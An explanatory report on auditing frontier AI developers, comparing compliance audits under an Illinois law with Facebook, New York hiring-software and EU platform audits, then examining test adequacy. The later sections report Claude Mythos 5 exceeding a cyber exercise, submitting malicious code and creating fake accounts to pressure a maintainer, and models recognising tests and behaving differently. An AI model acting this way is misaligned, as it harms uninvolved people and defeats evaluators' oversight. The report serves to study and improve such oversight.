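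### A clean audit

The hypothetical developer would probably do well under the narrow reading. Its log, test result and safety officer's signature are all in order, so the auditor finds no deviation from the biological section of the framework.

The hospital considering the model can read the published copy of the report, which will tell it that the developer substantially complied. But the developer may well have redacted the prompts for public safety, and a biologist would need to see them to judge whether the test was any good.

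The audit would still have been worth doing. Suppose the log had shown 340 prompts, and someone had deleted 40 of them after the model gave harmful answers to most of the 40. A compliance auditor with access to the logs could find the deletion, which would matter a great deal to the hospital. A developer is also less likely to delete prompts this way if it knows an auditor will read the logs.

Small changes to the promise or the test can change the finding in odd ways:

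| Promise | What the developer did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, at most 1% harmful answers | Ran 300 prompts, 2 harmful answers | Complied |
| 300 prompts, at most 1% harmful answers | Ran 280 prompts, no harmful answers | Deviation |
| "Appropriate testing" for biological misuse | Ran 30 prompts, no harmful answers | No deviation that an auditor could show |
| 300 prompts, at most 5% harmful answers | Ran 300 prompts, 12 harmful answers (4%) | Complied |

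The only developer with a finding against it ran 280 prompts and got no harmful answers, which is arguably the best result of the four. An auditor might excuse the missing 20 prompts as immaterial, but they would still be a departure from the stated procedure. Where the stated procedure is "appropriate testing", an auditor who objected to 30 prompts would have to judge how many would be appropriate, which is an adequacy evaluation. Homewood and colleagues note that such a reviewer might report that there isn't enough information to determine compliance. That report would be honest and more useful to the hospital than a pass.

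### When developers write their own criteria

Real frameworks have contained promises much like "appropriate testing". Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic would keep this promise whether or not it asked an expert. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its concrete security measures to "evolve substantially", and OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative".

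Some of this vagueness is reasonable. The science was young, and a company that committed to a detailed test in 2023 might have been stuck with a useless one by 2025. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments, in which the company names the event that would oblige it to act. A commitment such as "If the model gives a harmful answer to more than 3 of the 300 prompts, two outside biologists will review the results before release" lets the company change its tests and still gives an auditor something to check. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list any promises too vague to assess, so that the company can fix them before the next review.

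A developer may not want to make its framework more precise, because precise commitments make it easier for an auditor to find a deviation. In Illinois, a deviation can lead to a fine and a published finding, while a weak commitment may lead to neither. Critics therefore worry that developers will respond to compliance audits by promising less.

The Act largely allows this. A developer can raise its limit from 1% to 5% if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the justification to be good. The wording seems to let a developer change the limit on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework at the end of the month. An auditor would have to establish which version was in force on the release date, and might then find that the developer complied with it.

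A developer that weakens its framework must still cover all ten topics, and anyone can compare the new version with the old one or with a competitor's framework. The law firm Akerman sees a loose analogy with US securities law, in which companies disclose information and the public judges it. These restraints should discourage the most obvious weakening, but they work less well for technical details. A hospital, for example, can see that a limit has gone from 1% to 5% without knowing whether 5% is dangerous.

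The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the Illinois audit, wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. Once there was agreement on those standards, developers would no longer set all the criteria themselves, and an auditor could report that a framework was inadequate even if the developer had followed it completely.

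### Whether anyone can do the audit yet

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told an Illinois House committee in May 2026 that the bill's audit requirement was impossible to meet. The bill required auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but NetChoice said that there were no such standards for the safety of frontier models, no body that certifies auditors and no established method, and that the bill provided no way to create them. It said developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to commission a study of whether the auditors and standards could exist in time.

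NetChoice also objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable. The enacted text contains no such ban. If it did, auditors would have to judge whether each model was safe enough to release, and NetChoice's complaint about missing standards would be much stronger.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It also called the audit "relatively modest". The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework and does not evaluate the model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The audit can therefore go ahead while experts still disagree about safety benchmarks.

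This answers part of the objection well. An auditor can check whether a test was run on the right version of a model without a theory of dangerous capabilities. General standards for assurance on matters other than company accounts already exist, including the international one that accountants use, so auditors do not have to invent a method. But the reply depends on developers making promises that an auditor can check. The Center concedes that nobody can meaningfully audit the vague commitments in several existing frameworks, and it calls for concrete commitments, which the Act does not guarantee.

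NetChoice is also still partly right about qualified people. The Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and it bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Act creates no licence, no registry and no board to discipline bad auditors. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the text is accurate. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first and advise developers to start looking early.

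California has passed laws to develop audit standards and set up a register of AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026). None of this binds an auditor in Illinois, but it could give one standards to follow by 2028.

The Illinois text may also change before then. Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists plan to seek amendments before the Act takes effect. If legislators reopen it, they should define "internal controls", because the audit is modest enough to be feasible only on the narrow reading of that term. An auditor who has to judge whether the safeguards work would need the agreed standards that NetChoice could not find.

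## What compliance audits of technology companies have found and missed

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but regulators have required outside audits of technology companies since at least 2012. Public records exist for three kinds: privacy assessments of Facebook, bias audits of hiring software in New York City, and yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union. All three missed or avoided important problems. The cause could be an audit's scope, its criteria, the evidence the auditor saw, or the auditor's competence or independence, and each cause would need a different remedy in an AI audit.

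### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, including deceptive claims about how much control users had over their data. According to FTC commissioner Wilson (2019), the settlement required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, set up a comprehensive privacy programme, and have a qualified third party assess it. PwC carried out these assessments every two years.

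PwC's assessment for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. But according to CBS News, Facebook's executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misappropriated user data. An app developer had collected the data and sold it to the consultancy, against Facebook's rules. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, put the number of users affected at 87 million. Facebook did not tell these users at the time. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC or, as 9to5Mac noted, whether it had to.

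The app collected the data in 2014, before the assessment period began, so PwC was not assessing the controls in place then. But Facebook discovered the sale during the period. This was strong evidence about how well Facebook supervised outside developers, and an assessor who knew of it should have asked how many other developers had done the same.

PwC tested Facebook's privacy controls, but Facebook decided which controls to include. According to a passage of the audit report in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), Facebook identified the foreseeable risks and assessed whether its safeguards were sufficient, and PwC then tested whether the resulting controls were effective. PwC's opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica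 Data Transfers* quotes it. In correspondence about the assessments that EPIC (2018) published, Facebook defined its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. An assessor could find that all 61 controls worked without knowing whether Facebook needed more.

Financial auditors also start from management's assertions, but they test them against accounting rules that the company did not write. Facebook wrote both the assertions and the controls. The settlement required a programme that addressed privacy risks, but PwC's opinion seems to rely on Facebook's own description of those risks. An Illinois auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework will be in much the same position.

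Sampling would probably not have caught the problem. Suppose Facebook had 10,000 outside apps to police and PwC had picked 59 at random, a common sample size in financial audits. The sample would have had about a 0.6% chance of including the app that caused the problem. An auditor usually learns of a single serious incident only if somebody reports it.

The main failures were therefore in criteria and evidence. Nothing in the public record suggests that PwC's staff were incompetent or that Facebook's fee swayed them, but the redactions make both hard to judge.

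In July 2019 the US government filed a complaint alleging, among other things, that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme "reasonably designed to address privacy risks", as the FTC later summarised it. The allegation concerned the design of the same programme that PwC had found effective. Facebook settled for $5 billion and accepted a new order with much stricter terms for the assessor. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must now do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook may not mislead the assessor and must give it all relevant privacy information, including incident reports. According to the FTC's fact sheet on the order, only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. The committee also meets the assessor without management present. The programme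 under review now includes WhatsApp and Instagram.

The first assessment under these terms was more critical of Facebook. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the assessor found significant "gaps and weaknesses" but credited the company with real progress, such as checking for consent before it created facial recognition templates. Facebook was rebuilding its programme at the time, so some gaps were to be expected under any mandate. Still, this was a useful compliance audit, and it resulted from changing the assessor's instructions and access.

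The rule on incident reports seems the most valuable for AI. An Illinois auditor will depend on the developer's duty to hand over what is "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a developer might argue that information about an awkward incident does not meet that standard.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use this software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

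The auditor's central calculation is an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects one race or gender group, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, and an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.75 does not have to act on it.

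Three specialist firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced over half of the published reports. The city's rules specify what the reports must contain and which data to use. But they let auditors decide how to access the software, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

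Some of the 95% may not have broken the law, because they use no such software and have nothing to audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid these tools altogether. Others may have decided that their tools fall outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Employers make that decision themselves, and an outsider can't check it without knowing how they hire. Wright and colleagues call the missing audits "null compliance" because an employer with no audit on its website could have obeyed the law, avoided it or broken it.

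The figure of 18 could also overstate compliance. A covered employer needs both an audit and a notice, but the students found only 13 notices in the whole sample, so at least five employers with posted audits had no notice that the students could find. The count also doesn't show whether the audits cover every tool an employer uses. Employers with poor ratios have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published ratios are probably better than a full set would be.

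The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that enforcement also relied on complaints, and rejected applicants who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according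 to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The law's biggest weakness was its scope, because those it was meant to constrain could decide whether it applied to them. Illinois has mostly avoided this by tying its audit requirement to computing power and revenue, which are harder to argue about than whether software "substantially assists" a manager. The criteria were also narrow. The ratios cover race and gender but not, for example, age or disability, and they do not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Evidence was also limited because many employers do not record applicants' race and gender. The Comptroller's findings raise more doubt about the competence of the city's reviewers than about that of the private auditors.

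The audits have had some success. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, with figures about commercial hiring software that the public could not have seen before. Because the law prescribes the calculation, two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. The Comptroller's review also worked well. Its staff repeated someone else's check and compared the results, which is one of the strongest tests an auditor has.

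### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit by an outside organisation. The auditor assesses with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether they met all their obligations under the Act (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

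Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The platforms chose these firms, subject to the Act's conditions on independence.

These auditors were willing to criticize their clients. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports from late 2025, the latest round with full counts. Nineteen had a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, Stripchat's was positive, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. Opinions on individual obligations were much more favorable, with 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. A platform can evidently meet most of its obligations and still get a negative overall opinion.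 In the previous round, 11% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative.

KPMG, which sells audits in this market, describes the change as steady improvement by the platforms. Auditors could also have become more lenient, but leniency across the board seems unlikely because the share of negative opinions on one precise duty rose from 15% to 43%. That duty requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision.

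The results depended heavily on how precise the duty was. The Act's Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. Of all the duties in the Act, these are the most like an AI developer's safety framework. KPMG's counts for 2025 show how differently auditors treated them:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
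|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content about the decision (Article 16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

On the first two duties, auditors mostly reached firm conclusions, positive or negative. On the last two, their most common opinion was "positive with comments". KPMG attributes this to the articles' broad and subjective wording, and says more guidance is needed.

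Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly dealt with the vagueness by checking procedures. They asked whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had paperwork that matched the Act. For example, a platform must do an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. None of them named a feature that should have had an assessment and didn't. To do so, they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

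In the invented case, such an auditor would have recommended a clearer policy on when to run the biological test and said nothing about the 300 prompts.

Where auditors had clearer duties, they often did much more than review documents. KPMG notes that Zalando's auditors never found the company's controls strong enough to support an opinion on their own, so they always did some direct testing as well. No platform had controls good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone when checking compliance with the rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see.

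### Investigations and a change of auditor

Some auditors declined to judge some of the risk duties. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the European Commission was already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no conclusion on some risk duties for four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) in the first round. The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that fear of liability matters more, since the Commission might later contradict the auditor.

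The coalition's argument is weak. An auditor rarely sees everything, and can report what it found and what it could not examine. Under the coalition's policy, readers get the least help with the companies that most worry the regulator. In November 2026, for example, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw users into harmful sequences of videos, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). In the first round, TikTok's auditor had given no opinion on whether the company's risk assessment was adequate.

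FTI Consulting, which is outside the coalition, audited X in the first round and gave conclusions despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and use of data affected risk. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but could not produce it. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether it made some risks worse. This went further than checking procedures, because FTI was judging whether the assessment had left out something important.

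X declined to follow the recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the rules. For the second round it hired BDO, which followed the coalition's advice and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. KPMG's count for 2025 records no negative opinion on any of X's individual obligations, so a reader comparing the two years could easily think X had fixed the problems FTI described.

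The Act allows a company to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. X may have had other reasons for the change, but a company that can replace a critical auditor with one whose published policy is to stay silent has considerable control over what readers learn. FTI's work on X shows that an auditor can go beyond checking procedures even when the criteria are vague, and X's response may explain why few do. On the risk duties, then, the audits fell short first because of the criteria and then, at least in X's case, because of a lack of independence. The auditors' competence is harder to assess because, as Albert and other researchers found, the auditors described their methods and evidence too vaguely to follow.

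Some companies have published their 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to KPMG's summary of those guidelines, letting users state their own age is not sufficient, and high-risk content requires age verification. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push users towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI had reached the same view before the guidelines became the usual benchmark, so they can't fully explain the rating. But an auditor can much more easily tell a client that its safeguards are inadequate when it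 can cite a regulator's published position.

According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore need yearly audits under the same Articles 34 and 35, but its auditor has no comparable guidelines yet on what an adequate assessment of a chatbot's risks would contain.

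## Whether the testing was sufficient

Anyone judging whether the invented developer tested enough lacks guidelines, as does OpenAI's European auditor. The developer would pass a compliance audit because it ran its 300 prompts on the right version, got 2 harmful answers and had the safety officer sign off. An adequacy evaluator has to decide how much that result reveals about the danger.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes three ways for an outsider to check a developer's tests. The outsider can rerun them, which sometimes exposes scoring errors or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords a prompt. In a methodology review, experts examine the tests' design without rerunning them. In a holistic review, they follow the developer's argument from the test results to the safety conclusion. The Forum concedes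 that a methodology review can't catch mistakes testers made while running the test. So if an expert only reads about the 300 prompts, someone else still has to check the log.

### What the test measures

The developer wants to know whether its model would help someone make or spread a pathogen, but its test counts harmful answers to written requests. A grader might mark an answer as harmful when it only repeats a textbook. The model might also refuse every blunt request but still answer a series of innocent-looking questions from a user trying to fix a failing experiment, and those answers could be more useful to an attacker.

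Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Frontier Model Forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology instead of the ability to create a weapon. It also warns that "capture the flag" exercises, in which a person or a model searches for hidden data on a practice network, may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems.

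A model's answers can also be a poor guide to its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

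Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, by adding them to the summary from which it resumed its work. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. A tester who had only asked questions would therefore have badly misjudged how the model would act.

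The 300 prompts are also a question-and-answer test, so at best they show how the model answers people who ask for help. They provide little assurance about how the same model behaves when it works for hours as an agent.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The hypothetical developer promised to run 300 prompts, but it didn't promise any particular effort at elicitation. Suppose the compliance firm sent each prompt once, in plain words, and 280 of the 298 harmless answers were refusals. Each refusal shows that the model declined one wording once, but the model may still be able to give the harmful answer.

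An attacker who gets a refusal will probably try again, perhaps by posing as a vaccine researcher or splitting the request into parts. Suppose a biologist spends a week rewording the 300 prompts and gets harmful answers to 60 of them, or 20%. The model hasn't changed, and the compliance firm followed every step of the procedure. Its figure of 0.67% is a correct record of its test, but it can't be used to predict what a persistent attacker could get.

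Even repeating the prompts unchanged could change the findings, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If every prompt had a 0.67% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, someone who sent the same prompt 100 times would have a 49% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9933^100). Alternatively, two of the prompts might produce a harmful answer every time and the other 298 never. Testers who try each prompt only once cannot distinguish these cases, which call for different safeguards.

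An evaluator can reasonably demand that the developer state how much time, skill and computing power went into the test, and compare this with what a plausible attacker would use. If the attacker would spend a month and the testers spent an afternoon, the test was too weak. The evaluator can't demand that testers try everything, because they can always try harder.

### Which uses and attackers the test covers

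An overall rate can hide a concentrated weakness. Suppose 20 of the 300 prompts concerned one stage of producing a pathogen, and both harmful answers came from those 20. The rate for that stage is 10%, compared with 0.67% overall. If most would-be attackers get stuck at that stage, the overall rate is badly misleading.

An evaluator can check coverage by listing the ways somebody might misuse the model and seeing which prompts correspond to each. The list should include different attackers as well as different tasks. A beginner may need the whole process explained, while a trained biologist may need help with one difficult step and ask about it in technical language that looks harmless. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to check whether tests assume a single level of skill, or cover factual knowledge but leave out planning over several steps.

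Whether the testing was sufficient also depends on how the hospital will use the model. If the hospital plans to connect the model to its laboratory software, testing the model alone won't show what it could do with that software. The developer may reasonably leave this out, since it can't test every customer's setup, but the hospital should know that nobody has tested the combination.

### What 2 harmful answers in 300 can show

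Suppose, generously, that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that worry the hospital. The observed rate is 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67%, which is below the 1% limit. But the developer could have been lucky. An evaluator can allow for luck by asking how high the true rate, p, could be before a result of two or fewer harmful answers became less than 5% likely. That value of p solves

(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 + 44,850p²(1 − p)^298 = 0.05.

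The three terms are the chances of getting exactly zero, one and two harmful answers. The solution, about 2.1%, is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. The test result is therefore consistent with a true rate of twice the developer's limit.

| Harmful answers in 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

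All four results satisfy the developer's promise, which concerned the answers in the test. Only the first supports the claim that the true rate is below 1%, and only barely. With two harmful answers, the developer would have needed about 630 prompts to support that claim. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass the developer's test about 15% of the time, and rerunning the test after each failure would raise its chance of passing.

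The calculation assumes that the 300 prompts are separate pieces of evidence. If the compliance firm wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the model nearly always responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the effective sample size is closer to 30. Even with no harmful answers, the upper bound for a sample of 30 is 9.5%.

Since the prompts are not a random sample, the 2.1% bound applies only to requests like those in the test, sent in the same way. If real attackers ask differently, the true rate could be far higher.

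### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from usual. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see which would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. Among later Anthropic models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

This looks like a large safety improvement, but the later models were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers concluded that they could not be confident the improvement came from better-behaved models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness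 of testing explains the improvement.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than usual. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of them. It might be more careful on a network it believed to be real. So an evaluator who finds that a model suspected a test can't assume that the model behaved better than usual.

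Anthropic found that awareness of being evaluated shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

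The problem extends to ordinary questions. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the task the same and changed who the model thought was asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the person worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

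A model could easily recognise a test made up of three hundred blunt requests for help with a pathogen, sent one after another from a testing firm's account. An evaluator could ask the compliance firm to mix some of these requests into realistic conversations and compare the results. A large difference would cast doubt on the original figure. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the figure is sound, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

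### The 1% limit and the safety conclusion

Even a perfect measurement of the rate would not settle whether 1% is low enough. If people sent the released model 50,000 requests of this kind in a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 harmful answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much each answer helps, how many of the people asking could act on it, and what they could have found elsewhere.

A percentage may also be the wrong kind of limit. It suits harms that are common and individually small, such as rude replies. With pathogens, one complete answer to the right person could be enough to cause serious harm, so a better criterion might be whether a determined person with a given budget can get the help. An evaluator should also find out whether the developer chose the limit before seeing the results, because a company that picks 1% after seeing a result of 0.67% has not tested its model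 against that limit.

The last step is to draw a conclusion from the measured rate. If a model gave harmful answers to 0.67% of the test prompts, whether it is safe to release still depends on the safeguards around it, how determined its attackers are, and whether the company will change it next month. The evaluator has to check that the developer has some evidence for each of these or has limited its conclusion to what it tested.

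### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders have already done this kind of work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model to be dangerous to see how much biological, chemical or cyber harm a malicious user could do with it. METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of an earlier model, and questioned the researchers. It ran no tests of its own. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this kind of work "evidence analysis", as distinct from "fact generation", such as running a dangerous-capability test.

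METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the fourth, so a lot depended on its result. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version had overstated performance, and all the models were tested on a corrected version. OpenAI also strengthened the elicitation by adding biology protocols with deliberate errors to the retraining data, and it published results that helped distinguish refusals from lack of ability.

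METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats it as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore help improve the measurement but could not tell whether the result crossed the threshold.

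OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. The review did not cover the case of a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the result for others to use, because OpenAI had assumed attackers with fewer resources.

METR (2026) had more access and read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. This is the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would help to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR recommended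 investigating both test recognition and hidden reasoning more deeply. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR reviewed the new version too.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most instructive of these cases. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

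All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting employees write in a number. It also objected to the framing, because employees could read in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help rule a danger level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

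Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said the model fell below it. METR objected, but dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

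A careful compliance auditor with the survey records could have found that miscount. The defect in the answer options was more serious, and comparing the report with the records would not have revealed it. METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if a model can't fully automate AI research, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up progress dangerously.

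METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. Weeks of use without a major incident also made METR more confident in the sabotage review. An evaluator who has to give an opinion before release will not have evidence from public use.

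These reviews are also still optional. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic resorted to a survey because its tests had become too easy for its model, and independent testers are running into the same problem. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly every task in the test. Few very long tasks were left that could distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and METR had often had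 to guess how long those would take a person.

The upper end of that interval matters most for safety. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, it could not have told from this test whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. People have to judge whether an evaluation is any good, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement than having a computer check whether a program runs.

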